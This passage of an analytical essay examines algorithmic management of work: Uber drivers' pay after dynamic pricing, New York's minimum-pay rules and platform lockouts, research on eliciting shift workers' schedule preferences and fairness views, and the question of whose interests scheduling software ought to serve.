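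Binns and colleagues studied the change with 258 drivers who used data protection law to obtain their own records from Uber. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers calculated hourly pay first for the time Uber pays for, which runs only from accepting a trip to drop-off, and then for all the time drivers were logged in and available, which the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 also counts as work.

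| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time included | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time on a trip or driving to a pickup | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

All these figures are before fuel, insurance and other vehicle costs. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs at first and 53% later. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four fifths of the fall in pay. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for work than carrying passengers.

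Dynamic pricing may not have caused the waits. Drivers in the workshop complained of a large influx of new drivers, which would produce longer waits under any pricing system. Binns and colleagues say their design can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. A comparison with cities that kept the old prices for longer would help. The 258 drivers were also volunteers, from a UK workforce of about 100,000, and people with a grievance may have been keener to share their data.

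The evidence on Uber's share of the fare is more directly tied to the new prices. The average share per trip stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be higher on expensive trips, so the average share per trip can stay the same while Uber's share of total fares rises. If one trip costs £10 and another costs £40, a flat 25% share gives Uber £12.50. If it instead keeps 10% of the cheaper fare and 40% of the more expensive one, the average share is still 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

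Binns and colleagues calculate that the amount Uber keeps from each hour a driver spends on jobs rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. These amounts appear to be unadjusted for inflation. UK consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the midpoints of the two periods, so more than half of the increase may be due to inflation.

The evidence that pay became unpredictable is also mixed. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted drivers' pay in another year. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84% of the variation in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average. They conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge of which trips pay well may have stopped being useful. But a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79% of the variation in 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips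 explained 83% in 2024. If old experience had become worthless, these models should have failed too. Some of the 2022 model's poor result may come from the model itself or from changes in how Uber recorded its data. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern in time.

In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber says that it doesn't recognise the study's figures, that its average weekly share has been stable for several years, and that drivers see what they will earn before accepting a trip. Uber calculates its share differently from the researchers, for example by subtracting discounts given to passengers, so both sets of figures could be correct. Uber also said that UK drivers took home more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025. That is about £10,000 each for 100,000 drivers, but readers can't calculate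 hourly pay from it unless Uber also publishes how long drivers were logged in.

Uber also replied, according to the Guardian, that every driver is guaranteed at least the national living wage. If the guarantee covers only the time Uber pays for, a driver who spent 53% of their logged-in time on jobs would be guaranteed only about £6.50 per logged-in hour at the 2025 rate of £12.21. The drivers in the study earned well above that on average, so the guarantee would matter mainly to the lowest-paid drivers.

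Uber's spokesperson also pointed out that thousands of drivers continue to choose the platform. That is good evidence that driving for Uber beats their alternatives, but it doesn't show whether the pricing change made them worse off. If the American estimate applied in the UK, a driver with a surplus of 40% of her pay could lose 14% of that pay and still have good reason to continue.

### Pay set for each driver

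After the change, UK drivers' earnings also began to diverge. Of the 114 drivers with data for the whole year before and after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more, though the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Neither hours nor years of experience clearly explained who did better. Drivers who joined after the change had higher hourly pay than established ones, which is similar to what the Indian platform worker in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* complained about with newcomers.

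The legal scholar Veena Dubal, whom Binns and colleagues quote, calls this kind of system "algorithmic gamblification". She argues that when platforms use data collected on people at work to set their pay, workers can no longer build a stable income by working more or better. Each offer becomes a bet against a company that knows the odds. A fixed commission at least gave both drivers and Uber a reason to want higher fares, and let drivers check whether they had received their share.

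Chen and colleagues estimated reservation wages for nearly 200,000 drivers from Uber's ordinary records, so a platform could do the same and use the estimates to set each driver's pay. The driver in the earlier example gained $16 by working two hours at $20 an hour, when she would have accepted $10 for one and $14 for the other. A platform that knew this could offer her $11 and $15. She would work the same two hours and remain just as free to refuse, but her surplus would fall from $16 to $2.

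No published evidence shows that Uber sets pay this way. Its chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting trips according to drivers' preferences and behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This could simply mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them. The gap between the 93 drivers and the 21 fits Dubal's argument, but it would also appear if the new prices favoured certain neighbourhoods or times of day. A good test would compare what different drivers are offered for the same trip at the same moment, which the drivers' trip records can't show.

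### What happens when waiting costs money

New York City has tried to make platforms pay for more of the time workers spend waiting. Its minimum pay rules for ride-hailing drivers, in force since 2019, raise the minimum for each trip when drivers spend more of their time without passengers. A separate minimum for app delivery workers, which began in December 2023, also accounts for waiting time. Uber and Lyft responded by preventing drivers from logging in at quiet times, and delivery apps restricted access too. The companies blamed the city's rules for these restrictions.

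The delivery example shows why platforms would lock couriers out. If the platform has to pay at least $15 for every logged-in hour, 100 couriers cost it $1,500 an hour and 64 cost $960. The 36 extra couriers, who used to cost the platform nothing, now cost it $540 an hour to save customers 45 seconds. If it locks them out, it pays the same as it did before the minimum.

In this example, the pay floor doesn't raise couriers' total income. It raises hourly earnings from $9.60 to $15 for the 64 who get in, at the expense of the 36 who don't. Some of those 36 may find better work elsewhere, and a platform might raise its prices and pay couriers more in total. But the lockout is especially hard on people who have another job and can only deliver at certain hours. A courier who keeps checking the app until it lets her in is again waiting without pay, and the city's rules don't count that time because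 she isn't logged in.

A platform could instead limit recruitment, which would protect its current couriers but shut out newcomers. It could also introduce bookable slots, but it would then face the same questions about ranking that Deliveroo did. Uber drivers in the UK workshop suggested a less restrictive option, in which the company would advise them which hours to work. With a forecast of waiting times by hour and district, Ana could stay home on an evening when 100 couriers are likely to turn up, or still go out if she needed the money. Platforms already have the data for such a forecast, but they have little reason to discourage anyone from logging in as long as they don't pay for waiting.

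## What do workers want from a schedule, and how can software learn it?

An Uber driver shows which hours suit her each time she logs in. Denise's records reveal much less, because her store chose most of her hours. The $50 she would give up to avoid an early start was invented, and a real scheduling program would need an actual estimate. Economists have estimated such figures by offering people jobs with different schedules and pay, while computer scientists have tried to turn individual workers' wishes into models that software can use.

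### What a better schedule is worth

Ordinary wage data can't show what workers want from a schedule. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, found that US workers with irregular, changing schedules earn about 8% less than otherwise similar workers. This is probably because workers with skills or bargaining power that the data don't record get both better pay and better schedules, not because workers accept lower pay to get unpredictable hours.

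Mas and Pallais therefore built an experiment into the recruitment of telephone interviewers for a national call centre in 2016. Each applicant read two job descriptions and said which job they would choose if both were available. One was a 40-hour job from nine to five, Monday to Friday. For 640 applicants, the other was a 40-hour job in which the employer would set the hours each week with one week's notice. The hours could fall at any time from morning to evening, including weekends. One job paid $16 or $19 an hour and the other paid up to $5 less, with the gap chosen at random. The share of applicants who chose the regular job when it paid a given amount less shows how many valued regular hours at more than that amount.

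Some applicants barely read the descriptions. When one of the two jobs carried a note saying it was unavailable, 13% chose it anyway. If careless applicants choose at random, about as many of them must have picked the right job by luck, so roughly a quarter weren't paying attention. The researchers corrected for this with

corrected share = (observed share − *α*) / (1 − 2*α*)

where *α* is the share who pick the wrong job by accident, on average 14.5%. If 70% appear to prefer the regular job, the corrected share is 78%. The correction barely changes the average valuation, but without it people's preferences would look more varied than they are.

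The average applicant would give up $3.41 an hour, about 20% of pay, to avoid the employer-set schedule. Other groups compared the nine-to-five job with different alternatives, and these comparisons help explain why.

| What the applicant avoids | Lowest quarter would pay at most | Average | Highest quarter would pay at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer-set hours that change weekly | $1.63 | $3.41 | $5.20 |
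| Similar hours, but the same every week | −$0.05 | $3.42 | $6.89 |
| Noon to eight, Monday to Friday | −$0.24 | $2.39 | $5.02 |
| Nine to five, Thursday to Monday | $0.76 | $3.27 | $5.77 |

Applicants disliked evenings and weekends. If a job included those, they didn't care on average whether the hours also changed from week to week. The 20% that people often cite as the value of predictability is therefore mostly the value of avoiding evenings and weekends. The experiment also didn't test on-call shifts or less than a week's notice, so we can't use it to price Denise's three days.

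A later study, Desiere and Walter's *The Shift Premium* (2023), did find that workers want much higher pay for short notice. It surveyed 4,619 people, mostly Belgian night and shift workers, and asked each to choose between a day job at €15 an hour and shift work at €12 to €20. The median respondent wanted 22% extra for shifts that rotated predictably, but 38% extra if the employer announced the rotation only a week ahead. The difference is €2.40 an hour, or about €19 for an eight-hour shift.

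The two results may be compatible. The Belgian rotation included nights, so a worker with a week's notice didn't know until then whether she would be sleeping by day or by night. The American job had no night shifts. Short notice probably bothers people more when the possible shifts are further apart, so a late change from morning to night would be much worse than one from a nine o'clock start to a ten o'clock start. The Belgian respondents may also have answered with pay talks in mind, since a trade union commissioned the survey and recruited them.

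Employers' records also suggest that unpredictable schedules are costly to workers. Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, used the scheduled and actual hours of nearly a million employees of small US restaurants and shops. After large increases in the minimum wage, schedules became less predictable. Farkas treats hours that workers can't plan around as lost time, and estimates that the additional last-minute changes cost a worker $1–2 a week. Including the additional week-to-week variation raises the estimate to $13–30, more than the worker gained from the higher wage. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that week-to-week variation costs workers more than last-minute changes do.

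### Why the average is a poor guide

Suppose four workers would give up $0, $20, $60 and $320 a month to keep their Saturdays free. A program that uses the $100 average for everyone would spend $90 a month to free the Saturdays of the worker who doesn't mind working them, but wouldn't spend $150 to do the same for the worker who would give up $320.

Real preferences vary in much the same way. A quarter of the call-centre applicants would pay $65 or less per 40-hour week to avoid the employer-set schedule, and another quarter would pay $208 or more. About 60% put no value on setting their own hours, yet a quarter would give up at least a tenth of their pay for it. Women would pay about twice as much as men to avoid employer-set hours, but Mas and Pallais found no consistent differences by age, education or ethnicity, so an employer can't tell from a personnel file who minds working weekends.

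A tool that asks only about the timing of shifts would also miss how much people want more hours. The average applicant would accept $6 an hour less for a 40-hour job than for a 20-hour one. At a top rate of $16, that means choosing $400 for 40 hours over $320 for 20, or only $4 for each additional hour. Most applicants were unemployed, which may have made full-time work especially attractive, but many of Gap's part-timers also wanted more hours.

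Money is also an uneven measure of how much a schedule matters. In *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022) showed Walmart workers hypothetical job offers and found that people value better conditions more when they are better paid. Denise might give up $50 to avoid an early start, while a colleague who is behind on rent would give up only $10. A program that compares these amounts would assign the early start to the colleague, even if it does the colleague more harm.

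The same survey estimated how much workers value dignity, measured by whether they could express themselves, rely on co-workers and expect respect and fairness from supervisors. Workers valued a substantial improvement in dignity (one standard deviation) at 6–8% of wages. The way a manager handles a request may therefore be worth money to a worker, whichever shift she gets.

### Ways to ask

Preference elicitation is any method for finding out what people want in a form that software can use. The methods below differ in how much work they require from Denise and in what they miss.

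| Method | What Denise does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Availability form | Marks hours as possible or impossible | Which of the possible hours she likes |
| Ranking | Puts shifts in order | How much better one shift is than the next |
| Points | Divides 100 points among her wishes | Whether her wishes as a whole matter more than a colleague's |
| Pairwise comparison | Chooses between two schedules, many times | Anything the descriptions leave out |
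| Past swaps and refusals | Nothing extra | Why she made each choice |
| Free text | Writes what she wants | How she would trade one wish against another |

Denise can work on Friday morning but would rather not. If she ticks a box to say she's available, the program treats that shift the same as her favourite. Ranking the shifts would let her put it last, but a colleague might also rank it last because nobody else can take her daughter to school, and the rankings wouldn't show how much more the shift matters to her. If workers had points to spend on avoiding shifts, Denise might spend 15 on Friday morning and her colleague 80.

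Points have one clear advantage over dollars, because everybody gets the same budget whatever they earn. They also favour people with a single concern. A worker with five serious constraints has to spread her 100 points among them, so each one looks mild. (Workers may also exaggerate to get a better shift, which is a problem for the rule that combines their answers.)

Learning from swaps takes no extra effort from workers and relies on what they actually do. If Denise posts three Friday openings in a month and never posts a Sunday, the software can infer that she prefers Sundays. It should count every shift she posts, not only completed swaps. At Gap, most shifts posted at the last minute found no taker, so counting only completed swaps would miss many of the shifts people wanted to give up. Refusals are harder to interpret. When Tomasz turns down a delivery across the river, he may dislike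 the bridge, the distance or the fee.

Free text can capture wishes that don't fit a form, such as "I have my son every other weekend, starting on the 12th". A language model can turn that sentence into a list of dates, but it may start from the wrong weekend, so the app could show the worker the dates it has blocked and ask her to confirm them. Text seems best suited to exceptions like this, because few people can write down how many hours' pay they would trade for a regular Tuesday.

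Any method of learning workers' preferences has to be quick enough for people to finish. *Accommodating Employee Preferences in Algorithmic Worker-Workplace Allocation* describes a short survey for logistics workers and an open-source program that uses their answers to match people to workplaces.

### From answers to a model of one worker

In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) let 25 shift workers build models of their own preferences. The workers came from several industries, most often fast food, and earned $14.07 an hour on average. They used a web tool while a researcher watched by video and asked about their reasons.

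Each person began by listing the tasks they did at work. They answered nine questions about each one, on topics such as stress, physical risk and social contact, and then ranked the tasks. Of the eighteen people who worked as cashiers, six liked that task best and five liked it least.

For schedules, the tool offered six features: the type of shift, total weekly hours, weekdays only, a mix of weekdays and weekends, the same days each week, and the same number of days each week. Participants rated how much each feature mattered, then chose between pairs of schedules, 28 times on average. A statistical model estimated the feature weights that best explained their choices.

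The model, a logistic regression, gives each schedule a score by adding up its features multiplied by their weights. The probability that a worker chooses schedule A over schedule B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*score of A* − *score of B*))

Suppose Denise's weights are 0.2 for each hour and 1 for working the same days every week. A steady 25-hour schedule scores 6, and a changing 28-hour one scores 5.6. The model predicts that she would choose the steady schedule about 60% of the time. It also implies that steady days are worth as much to her as five extra hours of work a week, a trade-off she might struggle to state if asked directly.

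Finally, the tool showed participants their original ratings, the weights it had learned, the model's accuracy and five example schedules ranked by the model. Participants could choose either their ratings or the learned weights. Fifteen of the 25 chose the learned weights for schedules, although they paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to how accurate the model was.

The schedule models were poor at predicting workers' choices. They were right on 56% of the answers held back for testing, when a coin toss would get 50%. One likely reason is that preferences depend on combinations. A student may like long shifts on Saturdays and hate them on Mondays, and a model that scores each feature separately and adds the scores can't represent that. Lee and colleagues suggest more flexible models, which would probably need more answers or a good starting guess based on other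 workers' choices.

Participants' preferences differed widely. Almost every schedule feature was the most important one for at least one participant. Some wanted as many hours as possible, while others would give up hours for regular days or a preferred time. A single set of employee-friendly defaults would therefore disappoint many of them.

### Keeping wishes apart from beliefs about fairness

Denise may want every Saturday off and still think the next free Saturday should go to whoever has had the fewest. If software confuses what she wants with what she thinks is fair, it may misread her sense of fairness as a lack of interest in having Saturdays off.

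Lee and colleagues asked participants to choose a week's schedule for themselves and, in a separate round, to decide which of two imaginary workers should get a shift. The descriptions of the workers covered reliability, performance, seniority, volunteering for unpopular shifts, limited availability, and whether the person had recently received fewer hours or fewer preferred shifts than they wanted. After an average of 34 choices between workers, the models correctly predicted held-back answers 84% of the time, far better than the models of participants' own schedule preferences did.

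Participants also agreed more about fairness. Most put reliability and performance first, then need, and gave seniority little weight. But asking separate questions doesn't completely remove self-interest. On a scale from 0 to 1, full-time workers gave seniority an average weight of 0.30, compared with 0.10 for part-time workers, perhaps because full-time workers expected to benefit from it.

The researchers also interviewed three fast-food managers, all of whom wrote schedules by hand. They tracked staff preferences through a phone note, a paper file or personal conversations. They liked the idea of the models, and one thought the tool would help young workers who are nervous about speaking to management. All three favoured rotating whose wishes come first when workers' preferences conflict, and they preferred satisfying everyone to a similar degree over maximizing total satisfaction. One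 added that the fairest approach would be to draft several schedules and ask employees what they thought.

Some workers insisted that a person should still approve the result, because a manager can show empathy. Another worker expected a program to do better than a manager who kept scheduling him on days he had said he couldn't work. The managers saw example schedules, but no workplace used one, so the study can't show whether these models would improve workers' schedules.

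### What workers judge fair

In *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) interviewed three nurses and then surveyed 51 healthcare workers in Germany and Austria, and got a different answer. Two of the researchers later tested the self-scheduling app in a German retirement community.

When asked what fairness in scheduling meant, 25 of the 51 respondents mentioned only equal treatment, 11 mentioned only need, and 11 mentioned both. Nobody mentioned rewarding effort. The respondents then rated 18 short stories in which they and a colleague wanted the same day off. One person might have a doctor's appointment (need), few recent weekends off (equality) or a record of standing in for sick colleagues (effort). The table shows average ratings of the decision from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair).

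| Argument | The person making it wins | The person making it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equality | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Past effort | 4.11 | 4.99 |

So people who had endorsed equality in general thought a particular conflict should be settled according to need. One of the nurses made the same switch. She had complained about a colleague who worked only mornings because of her children, but decided on reflection that the arrangement was fair.

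The fast-food and retail workers in Lee's study put merit first, while these healthcare workers rated it last. Uhde and colleagues draw on a theory that performance counts most when a group's goal is productivity and need counts most when its goal is welfare, which would explain the difference. The questions also differed. Lee's participants decided who should get a shift, and therefore pay, while the healthcare workers decided who should get a day off. Someone could consistently believe that reliable people have earned more hours and that the person with a doctor's appointment should have Tuesday free. Scheduling software may therefore need one fairness rule for assigning hours and another for granting time off.

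Some respondents were given stories in which "the system" made every decision, while the rest were given stories in which the two colleagues decided together. Joint decisions scored 4.84 and system decisions 4.33. That gap is less certain than the ones in the table because it compares two groups of about 25 people, and the usual margin of error puts it anywhere from roughly zero to one point. None of the stories covered the ordinary case in which a manager decides.

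*Algorithmic Fairness in Shift Scheduling* later used interviews with 19 healthcare workers at three Swiss hospitals to refine general theories of workplace fairness into norms for shift schedules and the procedures that produce them. Such interviews can reveal concerns that a designer would overlook, but a sample of 19 is too small to show how common each concern is.

### When workers trust the algorithm more

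A warehouse experiment seems to contradict the preference for human decisions. For *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) worked with China's Alibaba for 15 days in a warehouse where employees collect products from lists. According to Olin Blog (2021), they randomly assigned 50 workers to receive their lists from either an algorithm or a person. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that the algorithm's group considered the assignment fairer and worked 16–18% more efficiently.

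In a passage quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers attribute the gain to how the company presented the assignment process, which they describe as "seemingly" driven by an algorithm. Better lists don't explain it. Workers apparently suspected a person, but not a machine, of playing favourites. This is more encouraging for employers than for workers, since the same trust could help an unfair algorithm escape scrutiny.

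*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reviews similar disagreements among other studies. Workers seem to respond well to AI management when they value consistency and expect bias from human managers, and badly when they want respect or empathy. A worker's private life rarely affects which products they should collect, but it often affects whether they should work on Saturday. So the warehouse result probably applies better to sharing out identical tasks, or equally unpopular shifts, than to choosing between one worker's wedding and another's medical appointment. Fifteen days is also too short to tell whether the gain would last after the novelty wore off.

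### When the answers mislead

Workers may ask only for what they think they can get. Mas and Pallais worried that job applicants would hide a wish for flexibility to look keen, so they promised that nobody would look at the applicants' choices before deciding whom to hire. They also put similar questions to a nationally representative sample with no job at stake. Applicants valued setting their own schedule at 2.8% of pay and survey respondents at 2.5%, so there was little sign that applicants hid their preferences. Denise has more reason to be careful, because the manager who might read her answers also approves her hours. An employer could let the program use each worker's answers and show the manager only the resulting schedule, although the manager could still guess some of the answers.

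Other workers don't know what to ask for, because no employer has ever given them a choice. Comparing complete schedules may help. One of Lee's participants first rated total hours among the most important features, but after the comparisons she agreed that they were the second least important. "Other things were actually important to me," she said. But a model that predicts only 56% of choices can produce surprising weights by chance, and a person may find reasons to agree with them. Asking her the same questions two weeks later would show whether she had discovered a stable preference.

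Even a correct model goes out of date when a child changes school or a class ends. Lee and colleagues recommend that workers repeat the exercise, but at 15 seconds a choice, 28 comparisons take seven minutes, which is too long to ask of people every week. Updating the general model a few times a year, and letting workers enter exceptions for particular dates in between, would be more practical. Each participant used the tool only once, so the study doesn't show how quickly the models go out of date.

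Past choices have a different problem. They are weak evidence of what workers want, because they partly reflect workers' need for money and the hours their employers set. If Denise picks up every Saturday shift while paying off a car repair, software that learns from her behaviour may keep giving her Saturdays afterwards. Farkas followed workers from one business to another and found that unpredictable hours depended mostly on the business, not on the worker's preferences. In the national survey by Mas and Pallais, people whose employers gave them irregular, changing schedules would have given up 27% of their pay for a regular one.

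Part of the remedy is to offer choices with equal hours and pay, so that only the timing differs. If Denise chooses a 24-hour week without Saturdays over one with them, money can't be the reason. The close match between the job applicants and the survey respondents suggests that people answer hypothetical questions like this fairly honestly when the options are realistic.

Workers' needs are the hardest thing to ask about, because explaining them can mean revealing an illness, a custody dispute or a pregnancy. The nurses Uhde and colleagues interviewed wanted to know why their coworkers got days off, but didn't want to tell everybody their own reasons. Scheduling by need can also consistently favor parents. A young nurse without children said coworkers assumed she could work 12 or 13 days in a row, as if she were "just a robot".

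Uhde and colleagues propose that software should detect a conflict, show the two people which changes would solve it, and let them reveal their reasons voluntarily, step by step. They didn't test this, and it could pressure whoever has the most to hide. An employer could instead give everybody three priority requests a year that need no explanation. Denise could use one for a hospital appointment and a colleague could use one for a concert, and nobody would have to know which was which. That would protect her privacy, but if both asked for the same day, the program couldn't determine whose need was greater.

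## Whose interests should a scheduling algorithm serve?

Even if Denise's store knew exactly what every worker wanted, it would still have to decide how much those wants should count against its own costs. On the employer-only view, the workers' wants needn't count at all, because the program should serve the company that pays for it. On the stakeholder view, the program should weigh the interests of everyone it seriously affects. On the limits view, the employer may optimize whatever it likes within limits set by law or a collective agreement.

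### The case for serving only the employer

The employer-only view has three premises:

1. The employer pays for the software and bears the losses if the store does badly, so it may decide what the software is for.
2. Workers have other protections: wages that make up for a job's drawbacks, the freedom to leave, and the law.
3. Where these protections work, bad schedules cost the employer money, so a program that only minimizes cost will avoid them.

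If Denise's store had to pay her an extra $50 for each clopening, for example, its program would choose the draft without the clopening to save $46, even if nobody had added a penalty for her sake.

The idea that unpleasant jobs must pay more goes back to Adam Smith. Fugiel (2022), in *Compensation for Unstable and Unpredictable Work Schedules*, applies it to scheduling by comparing an unstable schedule to a call option, which gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. On Tuesday, the store holds an option on four hours of Denise's time. Buyers of financial options pay a premium whether or not they use them, but Denise gets nothing unless the store calls her in. In a competitive labour market, she should also get a premium, one that grows as her hours become less predictable.

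### Do bad schedules come with higher pay?

Fugiel looked for this premium by comparing the same people under different schedules. The data cover 6,368 US employees aged 26 to 38, whom a national survey interviewed repeatedly between 2011 and 2018. The analysis predicts the following for an average worker:

| Schedule | Hourly pay | Same employer two years later | Likes the job very much |
|---|---|---|---|
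| Worker controls the times; steady hours, over a week's notice | $19.36 | 82% | 49% |
| Employer controls the times; steady hours, over a week's notice | $18.80 | 78% | 36% |
| Employer controls the times; a week's notice or less, hours vary by at least 25% | $18.30 | 70% | 31% |

Workers with the worst schedules earned about 5% less than those with the best, but the gap shrank when Fugiel accounted for benefits such as paid leave. It is therefore safer to conclude that bad schedules bring no extra pay than that they reduce pay. Neither result is close to the 20% of pay that Mas and Pallais found job applicants would give up to avoid employer-set hours.

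Most of the difference in satisfaction (13 of 18 points) appears between the first two rows, which differ only in who controls the times. Fugiel's results are therefore stronger evidence about control than about short notice.

A defender of the employer-only view could answer that people who don't mind unstable hours choose these jobs. If so, these workers should like their jobs as much as other workers do. Fugiel found some support for the claim that variable schedules bring flexibility. Among workers whose employers controlled their times, those with short notice and variable hours were 9 percentage points more likely to count a flexible schedule among their benefits than those with steady hours. But they were no more likely to do so than workers who controlled their own times.

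A stronger objection is that Fugiel followed people from job to job without comparing jobs at the same employer. When somebody moves from a bad chain to a good one, her pay and schedule may both improve, which could hide a premium that each chain pays for its worst shifts. This is plausible, since *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) reports that better-paying firms usually offer equal or better conditions. But even if such premiums exist, they aren't enough to support the employer-only view, which needs pay to make up for bad schedules across the jobs workers choose between.

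### How much does the freedom to leave protect workers?

Caldwell and colleagues review estimates of how many workers a firm loses when it cuts wages. Most studies find that a 1% cut drives away between 1% and 4% of the workforce, with a median of about 2%, so a 10% cut would drive away about a fifth. In a perfectly competitive labour market, a firm that cut wages by a cent would lose all its staff. Economists call the power to cut wages without losing everyone monopsony power, and a firm can have it even when many other employers are nearby.

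If a store changed its schedules in a way workers disliked as much as a 5% pay cut, and they reacted as they would to that cut, it would lose about a tenth of its staff. It would have to replace them, but the rest would stay and accept the worse schedules.

Power over wages doesn't by itself explain bad schedules. Sparing Denise a clopening would cost the store $4, and she would give up $50 to avoid it. Even a store with great power over wages would gain by sparing her the shift and paying her $10 less, which would leave the store $6 better off and Denise $40. This is probably the best defence of the employer-only view. Kline (2025) makes the related point in *Labor Market Monopsony* that wages below what workers contribute do not necessarily signal inefficiency.

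In practice, several things can prevent such a deal. The store may pay everyone in the same job the same rate, and it can't cut Denise's pay if she already earns the minimum wage. Caldwell and colleagues explain that a firm that offers everyone the same conditions will cater to marginal workers, who are close to leaving or joining, and not to the average worker. If a student who might quit doesn't mind clopenings, while a parent who can't afford to quit hates them, the store has little reason to remove them.

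Some workers leave. *Earnings Instability* (Ganong, Noel and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the instability in hourly workers' earnings to firms changing their hours, and provides evidence that unstable earnings lead more people to leave their jobs. In Fugiel's data, 45% of workers whose employers gave them short notice or variable hours had a better arrangement two years later. Leaving is therefore a real option for many people, but it is slow and helps those who leave more than those who stay.

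If bad schedules result from employers' power, they should be worse where jobs are scarce. LSE's *Low wage workers experience more volatility in hours worked* (2019) summarizes a US study that found low-wage workers' hours became disproportionately volatile when unemployment rose. But Fugiel found that workers with the worst schedules earned about 10% less than those with the best where local unemployment was 4%, and only 2% less where it was 8%. Fugiel traces this difference almost entirely to salaried and other non-hourly staff, who worked longer in good times without a matching rise in earnings, so we can learn little from it about Denise. High unemployment seems to spread bad schedules to more people without widening the pay gap between workers with bad schedules and those with good ones.

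The main premise of the employer-only view is therefore false for many of the workers who most need it to be true. Employers may still have good reasons to choose their own objectives, but they can't assume that wages already compensate their staff for the resulting schedules.

### Counting everyone the schedule affects

The stakeholder view holds that anyone who makes decisions about other people should consider the interests at stake. Schedules seriously affect workers, and a program's decisions are based only on what people write into it, so its objective should include workers' interests as well as the wage bill.

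One objection to widening the set of interests an algorithm serves is that there is no natural place to stop. Shoppers, suppliers and workers' children all have an interest in the schedule, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves. A store that tried to satisfy all of them might close and leave its employees without work.

Considering only serious effects removes much of this problem, since two extra minutes in a queue matter far less than three hours of lost sleep. The lack of an agreed weight also doesn't justify a weight of zero, which is as much a choice as $50. And the exact weight often doesn't matter. People who disagree about whether to penalize a clopening by $10 or $50 could still agree on Denise's schedule, since sparing her costs $4, less than either penalty.

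It is harder to say who has the right to choose the weights. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider why the public, and not only experts, should have a say in what AI systems do. They think the most promising reason is that an AI system might illegitimately coerce people. For this argument to work, its supporters would have to show that the system coerces its users, that the coercion is illegitimate, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts couldn't prevent it some other way.

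Coercion is easier to find in scheduling than in a chatbot conversation, because Denise may lose hours or her job if she refuses a shift, while a chatbot user can close the window. Whether this pressure is illegitimate depends partly on how good her alternatives are, and the evidence on workers leaving their jobs suggests that alternatives are often poor.

Giving everyone a say may also produce a bad result. *Position* (2026), which argues against aligning AI with people's aggregate preferences, points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory rules. Suppose fifteen of a store's twenty workers have children and vote to give every holiday shift to the other five. A schedule based on that vote would be unfair to those five, even though everyone's wishes were counted.

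### Limits that the employer can't trade away

Supporters of the limits view would protect those five with a hard constraint, such as a maximum number of holiday shifts per person. They argue that the employer should normally decide what to optimize, because it knows the business and bears its losses, but that some interests, such as rest, are too important to trade for a lower wage bill. A rule is also easier to enforce than a weight, because an inspector can check whether Denise had eleven hours between shifts but not whether the store gave her rest enough weight.

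The main difficulty is that an employer can make up for the cost of a rule by worsening conditions that no rule covers. *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability* reports that employers made schedules less predictable, by 20% per week, after the large minimum-wage increases that Farkas studied. Schedules also became more sensitive to bad weather that kept customers away. Under an eleven-hour rest rule, Denise's program would have no reason to give her twelve hours of rest, and it might cut her notice or take away the Friday shift.

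A collective agreement could deal with this better than a single law, because it can cover pay, notice and rest together and be revised when the employer finds a way around it. The IMF's *Labor Market Models Paint an Incomplete Picture* (2024) argues that worker representatives' knowledge of employers' constraints and working conditions helps them bargain. It adds that greater worker representation in Europe seems to have had few observable adverse consequences.

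The American evidence on unions is mixed but mostly favourable. Finnigan and Hale, in *Working 9 to 5*, found that unionized hourly workers were less likely to report varying hours between 2004 and 2013. *Compensating Wage Differentials for Mandatory Overtime* found no wage premium on average for people whose employers could require overtime, but did find one for union workers. In Fugiel's sample, however, 35% of workers with a union contract had variable hours they didn't control, compared with 28% of other workers. That comparison doesn't adjust for industry, so the gap may partly reflect the industries in which unions are common.

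An employer could also have the algorithm maximize total welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods for doing this, but they require each person's welfare to be a weighted sum of fixed features, such as weekly hours and free weekends. The schedule models Lee and colleagues built for individual workers had this form and did little better than chance. For now, a cap on something countable, such as clopenings per month, would be more reliable than a cap on estimated harm.

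### When one machine serves several people

Suppose a store adopts the stakeholder view and wants its program to learn what everybody values. Fickinger and colleagues call this kind of problem a multi-principal assistance game. Each person *i* has a private reward function *R*ᵢ, which records how much they value each outcome. The program has to maximize *W*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ), which might be the sum of everyone's rewards or the lowest individual reward. It starts without these reward functions and has to infer them from what people do.

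With a single person, the machine and the human have the same goal, so the human gains by teaching it honestly. With several, the machine pursues the best result for the group while each person pursues their own. A person's total payoff is

*α* × (value of their own choices while the machine learns) + (1 − *α*) × (value of what the machine does afterwards)

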